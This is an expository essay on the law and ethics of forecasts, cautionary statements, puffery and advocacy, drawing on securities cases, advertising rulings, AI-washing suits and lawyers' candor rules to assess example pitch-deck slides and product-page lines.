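A warning also has to reach the reader. Baxter, a maker of medical products, put its cautions in its annual report, but its executives often left them out when speaking to analysts. Easterbrook excused the omissions because the investors in that case had not relied on hearing the executives. They claimed that the false optimism had inflated the share price, and if the price reflected Baxter's optimism, it also reflected the published cautions. He added that an investor who had read or heard the forecast directly and relied on it would have had a good argument. A start-up's investor is in that position. The start-up's shares have no market price that could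 reflect a warning, so a caution in a data room she never opens does little to qualify the forecasts in the deck she reads.

### Can a warning protect a forecast its maker knows is false?

If the word "or" means that a company needs only one route, a forecast with a good enough warning seems to be protected even when its maker knows it is false, a result critics have called a license to lie.

The case against Ivax is the main authority for that reading. In an August 1996 press release, Ivax, which made generic drugs, admitted some problems but said it expected orders to improve. In a second release, on 30 September, it said it expected a loss of $43 million for the quarter. In November it announced a loss of $179 million, of which $104 million came from writing down goodwill, the value its accounts gave to businesses beyond their identifiable assets. Neither press release had mentioned a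 possible writedown. Investors alleged that Ivax's hopeful outlook had concealed a plan to write down goodwill.

Cox ruled for the company and wrote that if the cautionary language is meaningful, "the defendants' state of mind is irrelevant." The committee report that accompanied the 1995 Act supports this, since the committee told courts to examine only the warning and not what the speaker was thinking. Cox also held that a warning need not name the risk that materialises. Warning the investor of risks of similar significance is enough, because she then knows how dangerous the investment is and can decide for herself.

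The opinion went further on omissions. Ivax had published a list of factors affecting its results, which mixed known facts with assumptions about the future. The investors complained that the list as a whole was misleading because it left out the writedown. Cox treated the entire list as forward-looking, reasoning that executives would otherwise hesitate to explain their forecasts fully. He acknowledged that this might open a loophole for misleading omissions, but thought the warnings should put investors on guard.

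The SEC objected that the opinion seemed to protect a company whose warning knowingly left out a fact far more important than anything it listed. In an order on rehearing, *Alan M. Harris, Yitzchok Wolpin, Fausto Pombar v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), the Eleventh Circuit replied that the panel had not considered this argument because nobody had raised it. Since the court expressly left the question undecided, *Ivax* does not establish a right to hide a decisive fact.

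Baxter's case supported the opposite conclusion. The company had projected that in 2002 its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" and its operations would generate at least $500 million in cash. It repeated these projections until July 2002, when weak results sent its shares from $43 to $32. Investors alleged that Baxter had known about several problems, including the closure of two plants that made low-cost dialysis products and a sterility failure that had cost more than $10 million. Its warnings covered competition, manufacturing capacity, currency movements and many other risks, but did not change as these events occurred.

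Easterbrook thought the statute was nearly circular. A company needs the safe harbor only when its forecast, warnings included, is misleading, and an investor can then always say that the warnings were inadequate. He attributed this to a compromise in Congress between members who wanted no safe harbor and members who wanted to extend the SEC's older Rule 175, which had required only that a forecast have a reasonable basis. He considered warnings such as "all businesses are risky" worthless, but he also thought it was not enough for a company to name its lines of business. Otherwise, a company could list everything it did, add that any of it might go wrong, and escape liability "even if a precipice was in sight".

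He also considered what would have made Baxter's caution really useful, such as a growth range of 8% to 18% or the odds of growth below 10%. The statute requires a company only to point to the main things that could go wrong, partly because more detailed disclosures can help its rivals more than its investors. Perkins Coie's *Securities and Corporate Governance Litigation Group Update* reported that the appeals court reversed the trial judge's dismissal, holding that the investors needed access to Baxter's documents to find out whether its warnings were meaningful. Without those documents, nobody could tell which risks Baxter had regarded as important when it made the forecast.

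Company lawyers worried that if every warning led to document requests, the safe harbor would give companies little protection. A few years later, a lawyer at Paul, Weiss thought these fears had not come true, because *Asher* had arisen in a narrow context.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, faced the question in *Slayton v. American Express* (2010). American Express had lost money on high-yield debt, which is riskier than ordinary corporate debt. According to Pillsbury's *When Is a Cautionary Statement Not Meaningful*, the company wrote in its first-quarter 2001 report that it expected substantially lower losses for the rest of the year. In July it took a further charge of $826 million. The company had warned of "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector". The law-firm article *SEC Warns that Disclosure of a “Possible Risk” is Misleading* reported that the appeals court invited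 the SEC's views, and the agency answered that such a warning fails if the company knows the deterioration is already happening.

The court found that American Express had not shown its warning to be meaningful. The company still won because the investors had not alleged facts showing that its executives actually knew the forecast was false, and the safe harbor applies if there is either a meaningful warning or a failure to show actual knowledge. The court wondered whether Congress meant to protect a company that left out a major risk it knew about, and suggested that Congress give more direction.

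The clearest ruling against the company came in *In re Harman International Industries Securities Litigation* (2015). Harman sold portable satellite-navigation devices, and investors alleged that it had made optimistic statements while knowing that old stock was piling up. Its warnings were reasonably specific to its business, but they described obsolescence as a mere possibility, which on the investors' account was out of date. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a caution cannot be meaningful if it is misleading in light of historical fact, and allowed the suit to proceed.

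These rulings conflict less than the phrase "license to lie" suggests. In most cases, a forecaster knows that a forecast is false because of some particular fact, such as the letter. That fact is an important factor that could make results differ. A warning that omits it is incomplete under *Harman* and probably under *Asher*, while one that includes it gives the investor the information that made the forecaster doubt the forecast. State of mind therefore matters only when a company discloses all the main facts and still publishes a number it doesn't believe. On Cox's reading, the law protects that forecast. It is still a lie by the ordinary definition, but the disclosed facts allow a careful reader to detect it.

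A reasonable argument for tolerating this result is that judges can read a warning in an afternoon, while a dispute about what executives believed may take years, and companies that fear such disputes will stop forecasting. But the argument holds only if the warning is good, so it doesn't apply to a company that withholds the decisive fact.

### Six versions of the slide

The table applies these tests to six slides the assistant might write after reading the letter. The last column assumes that the company files public reports and so could use the safe harbor, though in fact it can't. The table leaves out whether the founder believes the number, because that depends on her, not on the wording.

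| Slide | Reasonable basis? | Letter disclosed? | Cautionary-language route, if available |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will reach $3.0 million in 12 months" | Weak: it counts revenue that is about to leave | No | Fails: no caution |
| The same, plus "Actual results may differ materially" | Weak | No | Fails: boilerplate |
| The same, plus "We may lose a large customer" | Weak | No | Disputed: *Ivax* helps the company, *Harman* the investor |
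| "At 8% a month, $1.2 million becomes $3.0 million in 12 months" | The sum is right, but nothing supports the rate or the starting point | No | Fails: no caution |
| "A customer with 30% of revenue is leaving. If the rest grow 8% a month, we will reach $2.1 million in 12 months" | Yes, if billing records support 8% | Yes | Passes, if the slide also names the other main risks |
| The same disclosure, with "$13.4 million in 36 months" | No: six months of data cannot support it | Yes | May pass, if the slide names the other main risks |

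The slide that presents only a calculation is misleading even though every word of it is true, which makes it the most tempting for a careful drafter. A founder could insist that she predicted nothing, because "at 8% a month" makes the claim conditional. But an investor who sees this rate and starting figure on a slide about the company's future will conclude that the founder thinks both are realistic. The answer about revenue growth on the deck's page of common questions is also true but misleading.

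The 36-month slide passes a lenient legal test. The cautionary-language route does not require a reasonable basis, so a company can disclose its main risks and still publish a number that it has no good grounds for. The older Rule 175 does require a reasonable basis and would not have protected the slide. An investor who sees both the letter and the number will probably treat $13.4 million as an ambition, which limits the damage. The founder could avoid the problem by labelling the number as an ambition.

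The warning "We may lose a large customer" misleads the investor about the probability of the loss, even though it names the right kind of event. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will lose its largest customer this year, and that customer accounts for 30% of revenue. The expected loss is then 3% of the starting figure, or $36,000, so she should lower the 12-month forecast from about $3.02 million to $2.93 million. But the company knows it will lose the customer, which takes $360,000 off the starting figure and lowers the forecast to about $2.1 million even if growth holds up.

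The warning may also leave her worse informed than silence would. People say that something "may" happen when it hasn't happened yet, so she will reasonably infer that no large customer has given notice, which makes the warning itself a half-truth. Adding other real risks, such as competition, interest rates or the economy, wouldn't help, because each one makes the list look more complete.

The founder might object that disclosing the letter will end the deal, and sometimes it will. She can still present the talks with the two chains, explain why the customer left, and chart how fast the other customers are growing. If the departing customer was an old one on a flat fee, that chart may be the best argument in the deck, but she can make it only after mentioning the letter.

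### SPACs, IPOs and proposals to protect more forecasts

A special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, is a shell that raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private business, which becomes public without an IPO of its own. For several years, these mergers could include forecasts that an ordinary IPO would not have included. The safe harbor statute excludes "blank check" companies, but the SEC defined that term to cover only shells that issued penny stock. Many SPACs didn't issue penny stock, and their lawyers generally advised that the safe harbor applied. Young companies with little revenue that merged with SPACs published projections running years ahead.

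Blankespoor and colleagues compared such projections with later results in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022) and found that only about 35% of companies met or beat them. If forecasters honestly gave the middle of the range of likely outcomes, about half of companies should do so, which suggests the projections were optimistic. The figure doesn't show how much of the optimism was deliberate. Because the companies went public within the same few years, one bad year for the economy could also have made many sincere forecasts miss.

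In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that removed SPACs from the safe harbor by dropping the penny-stock condition from the definition of a blank check company. The rules also required companies in SPAC mergers to disclose who prepared a projection, its purpose and the material assumptions behind it. Revised SEC guidance added that a projection based on past results should not appear more prominently than those results. Similarly, the founder's slide would benefit from a chart of the previous six months, split by customer, to show where the growth came from.

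The law professor Amanda Rose had opposed the change in a submission to the SEC. She argued that removing SPAC mergers from the safe harbor would not put them on equal terms with IPOs, and that the mistake was excluding IPOs. In her view, that exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of management's projections in IPOs, which harms reasonable investors.

Sidley Austin's *IPO Modernization* (2026), a letter to the SEC from a law firm that advises companies and underwriters, makes a similar case. Companies routinely prepare projections before an IPO but generally remove them from the material investors see. The letter says the safe harbor "arguably" does not apply to IPOs, but the statute expressly excludes them. It asks the SEC to permit projections a company has prepared in good faith, on a reasonable basis and with appropriate cautions, and it supports Congress extending the safe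 harbor.

Rose and Sidley are right that withholding forecasts has a drawback, since an IPO investor without management's forecast must make her own with less information. But the SPAC results suggest that she would have to discount any forecast she was given. Requiring forecasts to be made in good faith and with a reasonable basis would help only if somebody enforced the requirement. Sidley's version is at least stricter than the 1995 cautionary-language route, which has no such requirement.

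None of the related reforms the SEC had announced by mid-2026 changed the safe harbor for forecasts. In June, Dunshee (2026) surveyed five recent rulemakings and described proposals to make quarterly reports optional, reduce disclosure by smaller companies and widen access to a quicker form of share offering. Only a change to the SEC's settlement policy was final. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had asked in May, in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets Through Regulatory Simplification*, for ideas on modernising IPOs, including the rules on what companies may tell investors beforehand. Sidley was responding to that request.

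Atkins also mentioned a September 2025 policy statement in which the SEC accepted that companies may require shareholders to arbitrate securities claims. If many companies do so, courts will rule on fewer disputes about cautionary language, and the disagreement over *Ivax* could remain unresolved for longer.

In February 2026, Atkins suggested a new safe harbor for companies whose risk warnings leave out the effects of widely publicised events likely to affect most businesses, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). Companies now list such risks largely to protect themselves in court. In remarks quoted by Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures* (2026), Atkins argued that companies freed from listing nearly every contingency could focus on risks "more distinctive to their business". The proposal would not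 excuse anyone for hiding a customer's notice, which is neither publicised nor common to most businesses. It might make such an omission easier to notice, since a reader with only a few risks to consider may well ask about the customers.

### Do readers discount after a warning?

Both the safe harbor and the bespeaks caution doctrine assume that investors use warnings to correct for optimism. Easterbrook was confident that "market professionals are savvy enough to discount projections appropriately." That may be true of professionals who trade Baxter's shares, but experiments with other readers offer less support for the assumption.

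In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Mercer, Palmiter and Taha showed people an advertisement for a mutual fund with high past returns. American regulators require such advertisements to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results. The standard warning did not make people less willing to invest or lower the returns they expected. A stronger warning that high returns generally do not persist was much more effective.

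Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar up close gave them suggestions. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were too high, and some of the estimators they advised were told this. Advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed. The estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the exaggeration, so their estimates were less accurate than those of estimators who weren't told.

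Neither experiment involved start-up investors or revenue forecasts. A venture capitalist has more at stake than someone guessing the value of a jar of coins, and can ask questions. The coin experiment also concerned a conflict of interest, which investors already assume in a pitch deck. It still suggests that adding a disclaimer to a draft carries a risk, because a founder who sees "Actual results may differ materially" at the bottom of a slide may feel freer to raise the forecast above it.

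The mutual-fund result is more directly relevant to how warnings are worded. Readers already knew that "Past performance does not guarantee future results." The stronger warning worked because it gave them a reason to expect lower returns. Similarly, an investor already knows what "We may lose a large customer" says, but "A customer with 30% of our revenue has given notice" gives her a reason to lower her estimate and a rough idea of how far.

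## Puffery in marketing claims

The marketing manager's product page raises a similar question about how far she may go in praising the software. Sellers have long been free to call their goods wonderful without proving it, because the law treats such puffery as too vague or exaggerated for any reasonable reader to rely on. "Scheduling your team will love" is puffery, but the company would need a study to back up a factual claim like "Clinically proven to save 10 hours a week." Much of what people ask an assistant to write falls between the two.

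### How judges came to excuse it

One of the best-known attempts to use this defence failed. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company sold a device for warding off influenza, and promised £100 to anyone who caught the disease after using it three times a day for two weeks. A customer named Carlill followed the instructions, caught influenza and claimed the money. The company argued, among other things, that its promise was a "mere puff". In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the English judges Lindley, Bowen and Smith ruled that the company had to pay.

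Lindley relied on another sentence in the advertisement, which told readers that the company had deposited £1,000 with the Alliance Bank to show its sincerity. Having printed that to make people take the promise seriously, the company could hardly argue that they should have ignored it. Bowen added that a promise's extravagance did not excuse the advertiser from keeping it, since he presumably made it because it was profitable. If the scheduling company wrote "Save ten hours a week or your next month is free", it would probably owe a free month to the clinics that saved less.

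The classic American defence of puffery comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *Vulcan Metals Co. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (Hand, 1918). The buyer of a vacuum-cleaner business sued for deceit, partly because the seller had overpraised the machine. Hand reasoned that a seller who praises a machine he thinks is poor misstates a fact, namely what he believes, so being an opinion is not enough to excuse the praise. He excused it because "There are some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously". He compared it to a campaign manager's claims before an election, which listeners expect and would be suspicious not to hear.

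Whether Hand excused puffery depended on the buyer. A chemist's opinion of a compound means something different to a layman, who may have to rely on it, than to another chemist. The buyer in *Vulcan Metals* was taking over a business and had been free to test the cleaner. "As between manufacturer and customer, it may not be so," Hand wrote. A clinic manager reading a product page is a customer, so his reasoning may not cover her. A free trial would put her closer to the *Vulcan Metals* buyer's position, at least for qualities she can judge in a few weeks.

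The seller had also said that the cleaners had never been on the market. There was evidence that local agents had sold some in the western states, though perhaps fewer than 60. Hand held that a jury should consider the seller's claim, because it was a definite statement about the past and a buyer might well have wanted to know how those sales had gone.

Puffery can become a factual claim when a seller puts it next to factual comparisons. Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995. It later ran advertisements that ended with the slogan and compared its "fresh, vine-ripened tomatoes" with competitors' remanufactured tomato paste, and its filtered water with "whatever comes out of the tap". Pizza Hut sued under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue over false advertising that harms them, and won before a jury. The trial court barred Papa John's from calling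 its pizza or ingredients "better" and awarded Pizza Hut about $468,000.

On appeal, *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (Jolly, 2000) held that the slogan was puffery on its own, because nobody can measure "better" when it describes the taste of a pizza. But the advertisements had defined the word, so a reasonable customer would understand that fresh-packed tomatoes, fresh dough and filtered water made a better pizza. The jury had enough evidence to find that these ingredients made no measurable difference. The overall message was misleading even though the individual facts about tomatoes and water were true.

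Papa John's won anyway, because Pizza Hut had no evidence that the misleading claim affected what customers bought. Courts presume that a literally false claim misled people, but when a claim is true and misleading, the competitor has to show that it affected purchases, so it is safer to publish than a false one.

### Telling praise from a claim of fact

To decide whether a marketing claim is puffery, judges now tend to ask whether it is specific, whether anyone could measure or disprove it, and whether its audience would take it literally. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, collects these rulings on her blog.

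A company's video called its product "the smartest self-cleaning litter box" and then listed particular features, which a competitor argued implied that other litter boxes lacked them. According to *hashtags are plausibly infringing; sales claims plausibly false* (Tushnet, 2023), the court held that the phrase was puffery and that the heading below the video, "Features You'll Love", confirmed this. In another case, a slide comparing two fundraising platforms stated that one of them, DealMaker, did not offer "checkout in under one minute". By contrast, *literal falsity of claim that website doesn’t allow checkout* (Tushnet, 2023) reports that the court found this claim specific, measurable and probably false, because DealMaker showed that a customer could check out in that time.

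The tests sometimes conflict. "Saves staff time" isn't specific because it gives no amount, but a clinic could disprove it by timing its receptionists. "Turns a week of phone calls into a coffee break" gives amounts, but hardly anyone would take it literally. In such cases, the judgment should rest on how readers are likely to understand the claim, because it can deceive them only through what they think it means. Numbers and testable details matter mainly because they make readers more likely to treat the claim as information.

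Context therefore matters, and the results are hard to predict. Tushnet (2025), in *“wholesome” not puffery in context, court finds*, describes a ruling that "wholesome", which sounds like vague praise, was not puffery on snack packaging that also had pictures of whole fruit and a Whole Grains Council stamp. The customer who sued complained that 14 of the product's 19 grams of sugar were added. The same court dismissed "what we bake in is as important as what we leave out" as unmeasurable opinion.

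Tushnet (2026), *Temu’s “cheaper and way better quality than Shein” claims were potentially falsifiable*, describes a ruling that the shopping app's claim could potentially be proved false. It is not obvious why "way better quality" should be more factual than "better pizza", except that it names a rival and comes with a claim about price. Tushnet (2026), *mix-and-match ad campaign actionable but “instant whitening” claims were mere puffery*, reports that a federal court in California held in April 2026 that Hismile's "instant whitening" claims were puffery. That is hard to reconcile with the usual tests, since anyone could check the claim by photographing teeth before and after.

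A company without evidence for a number may be tempted to make the claim vague enough to count as puffery. Changing "saves ten hours a week" to "gives you your week back" makes a lawsuit harder to win. But some clinic managers will still conclude that the software saves a lot of time, and the company has no more reason than before to think it does.

### Evidence before publication

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC looks for a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, according to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*. The FTC attached the statement to its decision in *In the Matter of Cliffdale Associates, Inc., et al* (1984), about a "Gas Saver Valve" for cars. It ordered the sellers to stop claiming that the valve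 was unique and that most vehicles needed it, and restricted what they could say about fuel economy.

In its 1983 statement, the FTC said it would generally not pursue puffery, meaning obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. But if reasonable people could read an advertisement in two ways and one reading is false, the seller is responsible for the false reading, even if a more careful reader would have chosen the other.

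Advertisers need substantiation for factual claims, meaning evidence they hold before publishing. The FTC's policy statement on substantiation, listed in its *Legal Framework for Commission Action*, requires them to have a reasonable basis for objective claims. The amount of evidence they need depends on factors such as the type of product, the cost of the research and the harm a false claim would cause. If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "tests prove" or "studies show", the advertiser must have at least that much. Lawyers treat claims that cite proof as a separate category, and Beebe's *Trademark Law* (2014) gives them their own part of the chapter on false advertising.

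The substantiation rule requires a company to have evidence for a claim before making it. Pizza Hut had to show that Papa John's had misled people, and an investor has to show that a company's statement was untrue. By contrast, the FTC can object to "Front desks lose eleven hours a week to scheduling" because the company had no evidence for it, even if a later survey finds that the figure is right. The rule therefore covers much of what Frankfurt called bullshit. It matters a good deal for copy drafted by language models, which sometimes invent product attributes.

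British and European rules make a similar distinction. Britain's advertising code permits obvious exaggerations, and claims that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, as long as they do not materially mislead. It also requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for claims that consumers would regard as objective. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices accepts exaggeration as a normal part of advertising when it is not meant to be taken literally. That directive protects consumers, so a dental clinic buying software would usually rely on separate EU rules about misleading advertising to businesses.

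### What companies tell investors about themselves

Courts also use the puffery doctrine in securities suits, where it protects vague statements about the present as well as hopes for the future. *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (Cabranes, 2019) is a leading example. The health insurer Cigna published a code of ethics that mentioned its responsibility to "act with integrity", and its annual report referred to "policies and procedures" for following the rules. Between April 2014 and December 2015, Cigna received more than 75 notices from the regulator of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people. In January 2016 the regulator suspended new enrolments in Cigna's plans.

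Shareholders sued Cigna and lost. Cabranes called the company's code of ethics a "textbook example" of puffery, because no reasonable investor would take a general commitment to integrity as a statement that the company was obeying the law. He contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a solar-panel maker that had given investors enough detail to rely on by describing its pollution equipment, its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day and its record of no penalties.

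The ruling does not protect everything in a code of ethics. Pomerantz, a law firm that represents investors, reports in *Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud* that the jeweller Signet soon cited *Singh* to defend its own code's statements about harassment. The judge refused to dismiss the case and said that *Singh* had not changed the law on materiality.

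Judges now apply the same distinction to "AI washing", in which companies overstate what their AI does. The consultancy Keystone counts about 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, around 8% of the federal total. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) examined nine early rulings in such cases. All nine dismissed at least part of the claims, often because the complaints lacked facts showing that the statements were untrue.

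The software company GitLab said it was "positioned as the leading AI-powered DevSecOps platform" (DevSecOps combines writing, securing and running software). It also announced that customers already had 14 AI features and had reported efficiency gains "upwards of 50%" from one of them. Investors sued, and in *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2025) the judge treated the first statement as puffery and the numbers as specific factual claims. The judge still dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it, because the investors had not identified any feature that was missing when GitLab said it was available.

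Investors did better against GigaCloud, an online marketplace that claimed to use "complex AI software" in its operations. Former employees said the company relied on manual computations. A&O Shearman's *SDNY Grants In Part And Denies In Part Motion to Dismiss Claims* (2025) explains that the judge considered general praise of the technology to be puffery but let the claims about using AI proceed. GigaCloud later settled the whole case for $2.75 million, according to the investors' law firm, Kessler Topaz (*GigaCloud Technology Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*). In a similar 2023 ruling in Ohio, Mealey's (2023) reported, the judge considered it mere optimism to call a lender's AI "magical" but thought investors could check whether it approved more loans at lower rates than traditional systems.

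What a speaker knows can also stop a statement from counting as puffery. Five9, which sells call-centre software, told investors in June 2024 that it still expected 16% revenue growth that year. Former employees said that its chief executive had already admitted to staff that the business was "struggling". A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Denies In Part Motion To Dismiss* (2026) describes a February 2026 ruling in which the judge accepted that boasts about "leadership in AI" were puffery but refused to treat the repeated forecast that way.

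All of these rulings came before trial, and most depended on how much detail investors, as outsiders, could supply about the companies. Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues (2026) conclude in *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules* that courts are applying settled law to a new technology. Another group of defence lawyers warns in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that the puffery defence will not protect aspirational language that a company pairs with hard metrics. Papa John's had the same problem when it paired a slogan with specific claims about tomatoes and tap water.

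Itshak and Keren-Or On, a brother and sister, founded the start-up Movado to build a phone app that would analyse people's muscle and joint problems. Their June 2020 investor deck described the app in the present tense, with one slide reading, "The app is visually monitoring the user". Kevin Kulak lent the company $250,000. When his lawyers later questioned Keren-Or, who had prepared the deck, she admitted that there had been no working product at the time and that the platform was only a "vision".

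McCormick (2026), in *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*, found that the deck misrepresented the technology and that Keren-Or knew it. Keren-Or's brother, who reviewed the deck and sent it out, said that management had supplied the information and that he was not a technical person, but McCormick found that he had, at a minimum, recklessly disregarded the truth. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), the decision suggests that Delaware judges will not always accept AI washing as puffery.

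A drafter can easily make the same mistake by changing a verb. If the scheduling company is still planning a feature to predict missed appointments, a clinic that reads "Predicts no-shows" will think the feature already exists. "We're building a tool to predict no-shows" is nearly as attractive and doesn't mislead anyone.

### Whether people really ignore it

The doctrine assumes that reasonable people don't rely on puffery. Tushnet (2019) writes in *Rebecca Tushnet, Harvard Law School, On Puffery* that courts reach this conclusion "without evidence". She adds that the conclusion is partly about how consumers ought to behave, and that it affects who bears the cost. Under the doctrine, a customer who believes a boast bears the loss herself.

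The evidence that does reach court is often thin. Browne (2012), in *Business Lies and the Puffery Defense*, cites a 1985 case in which a consumer testified that such claims "go in one ear and out the other". This is only one buyer's impression of how he or she responded to advertising, and people may not notice everything that influences them.

Papa John's own research suggested otherwise, since 48% of respondents believed its ingredients were better than those of other national chains. Jolly was right that respondents might have formed this belief by eating the pizza. A better study would have shown the slogan to one randomly chosen group and not to another. If 48% of the first group and 40% of the second held the belief, the slogan would have raised the share who held it by about eight percentage points.

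Two studies count against the idea that empty praise has no effect. In 1980, Herbert Rotfeld and Kim Rotzoll examined how people understood claims in real advertisements and found that many believed the puffs. In 1994, Gregory Carpenter, Rashi Glazer and Kent Nakamoto reported experiments with impressive-sounding but irrelevant attributes, such as "alpine class" down in a jacket. Participants could prefer the product with the attribute even after learning that it made no difference, though "alpine class" is a little more specific than most puffery. Neither study measured how many dental clinics would choose their software because of a slogan.

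The second finding also shows that a person can be influenced by a line without believing it, though courts tend to treat influence and belief together. Hand conceded in 1918 that puffing induces "a compliant temper in the buyer", in a subtler way than by persuading him that the claims are true. If "Scheduling your team will love" puts a manager in a good mood, it has influenced her without giving her a false belief. That may be a reason to dislike advertising, but it is a weaker reason to call the line deceptive.

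Ivan Preston, an advertising scholar and persistent critic of the puffery doctrine, thought that puffery often creates false beliefs. He argued that sellers keep paying for it because it works, and that vague praise implies facts. For example, someone who reads that a product is the best may infer that somebody has compared it with others. The law professor David Hoffman argued in 2006 that judges who talk about reliance are often really deciding whether the speech encourages a kind of buying that they think is good for society. If so, that would help explain why courts rule differently on similar phrases.

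The case for keeping the doctrine is mostly practical. Jolly quoted an earlier decision's warning that the advertising industry "would have to be liquidated in short order" if every boast counted as a factual claim. Without some exception, a bakery might need a survey before it called its bread delicious. Hand borrowed another argument from Justice Holmes, who worried that buyers would later treat ordinary haggling as a guarantee of quality.

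These are good reasons to keep lawsuits over words like "love" and "delicious" out of court. They do not show that readers ignore those words, and they do little to justify rulings that excuse a claim as testable as "instant whitening". A writer should therefore treat a finding of puffery as a prediction about liability, and consider separately what readers are likely to believe.

### Six lines for the product page

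The scheduling company's only evidence is its pilot, in which 9 of 12 clinics saved staff time. The table grades six lines the marketing manager might ask for.

| Line | What a clinic manager would probably take from it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Scheduling your team will love" | The company is proud of its software | Puffery |
| "The smartest scheduling software in dentistry" | Much the same, if the line stands alone | Puffery, unless a comparison gives "smartest" a meaning |
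| "Saves staff time" | A typical clinic will save a worthwhile amount | Factual, with some support; needs the pilot result beside it |
| "Three in four clinics save staff time" | Someone has studied clinics in general | Misleading: the figure comes from 12 pilot clinics |
| "Saves 10 hours a week" | A typical clinic will save about that much | Unsubstantiated |
| "Clinically proven to save 10 hours a week" | A proper study measured the saving | Unsubstantiated, and invents the proof as well |

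The first line is safe because it commits the company to almost nothing, but by Hand's reasoning it could still be insincere. If receptionists at most of the pilot clinics had told the company they hated the calendar, it would be expressing an opinion it had no reason to hold, and it should choose another line.

The meaning of "the smartest scheduling software in dentistry" depends on what appears beneath it. The phrase is only a boast above a photograph of a tidy front desk. But if it sits above a chart in which the company's product has ten ticks and its rivals have four, readers will take "smartest" to mean that the product has more features, so the ticks need to be accurate.

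"Saves staff time" is the hardest claim to grade. A court might call it too vague to matter, and the pilot provides some evidence for it, but a manager who reads only the claim has to guess how many clinics benefited. The easiest solution is to print the pilot result directly below it. Papa John's also used context with its headline, but here the context would be a fact that supports the claim.

The same result becomes misleading when "three in four clinics" replaces "nine of twelve", because the new wording leaves out the sample size and seems to describe clinics everywhere. Even if the 12 clinics had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) would run from about 47% to 91%, so the true share could plausibly be under half. Clinics that volunteer for a pilot are probably keener on new software than most, which makes the true share even harder to estimate.

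The pilot result doesn't support either of the last two lines, because it includes no figure for hours. "Clinically proven" makes the claim worse, because dentists are used to seeing those words on products tested in a trial. A footnote reading "Based on a 12-clinic pilot" wouldn't fix the claim, since the pilot didn't support it. Even an accurate correction, like a warning about a forecast, only helps if the reader sees it. In *Vulcan Metals*, the contract mentioned that the sellers had been selling the cleaners, but two of the three judges thought a buyer could easily miss a correction there.

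### Making the most of the pilot

The manager can still have a confident page. It could open with "Scheduling your team will love" and continue, "In our pilot, nine out of twelve dental clinics saved staff time." The second sentence is short and concrete, and a clinic manager learns from it that clinics like hers have tried the software. If the company offers a free trial, it can invite her to time her front desk before and after she starts using the software.

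The company may be able to say more if it checks its records. Suppose it finds that the nine clinics saved a total of 36 hours a week, including 10 at one clinic, and that the other three saved nothing. The nine saved an average of four hours each, but the average across all twelve is three. "Save up to 10 hours a week" would be true of one clinic and would lead most managers to expect too much. "Clinics in our pilot saved an average of three hours a week" is a fair headline. The page could also give the best result, 10 hours, as long as the average appears beside it.

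The manager should also find out why three clinics saved nothing. If all three had a single dentist and few bookings, the company could write "Built for clinics with two or more dentists". Three clinics are too few to prove that small practices never benefit, but the company wouldn't be claiming that. It would be telling readers whom the product is for, which would spare some small practices a subscription they may not need.

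## One-sided briefs and the ethics of advocacy

A lawyer has more freedom to take sides than a marketing manager does. In a brief she can leave out facts that help her opponent and argue for a conclusion she doubts, and few judges would call her dishonest for either. But she has duties to the court that a marketing manager doesn't have, and her freedom depends on the assumption that somebody else will argue the other side.

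In the United States, a lawyer's duties come mainly from the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a code that the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes. The ABA can't enforce it, but states base their own binding rules on it.

### Arguing without belief

Rule 3.1 sets a low threshold for making an argument. The ABA's *The Ethical Prohibition Against Pursuing Frivolous Claims and Lawyers' Duty to Investigate* (2016) quotes the rule, which requires a non-frivolous basis in law and fact and allows good-faith arguments for changing the law. LawShelf explains that, under the official comment, a claim isn't frivolous just because the lawyer thinks the court will reject it.

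Samuel Johnson told James Boswell in 1768 that a lawyer who shows warmth towards his client isn't deceiving anyone, because everybody knows he is paid to show it. Model Rule 3.4(e) helps make this true by forbidding a lawyer at trial to give her personal opinion on whether her client's cause is just or a witness is telling the truth. The comments to Rule 3.3, which the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal* reproduces, also help by treating most litigation documents as assertions by the client.

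In *Vulcan Metals*, Learned Hand thought a seller who praises a machine he considers poor misstates his own belief. A lawyer who writes "The termination was invalid" doesn't do that, because judges don't read briefs to find out what lawyers believe.

### What she must tell the judge

Rule 3.3 covers candor towards the court. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a judge, and must correct any false statement of material fact or law she made earlier. She may not offer evidence she knows to be false, even if her client wants her to.

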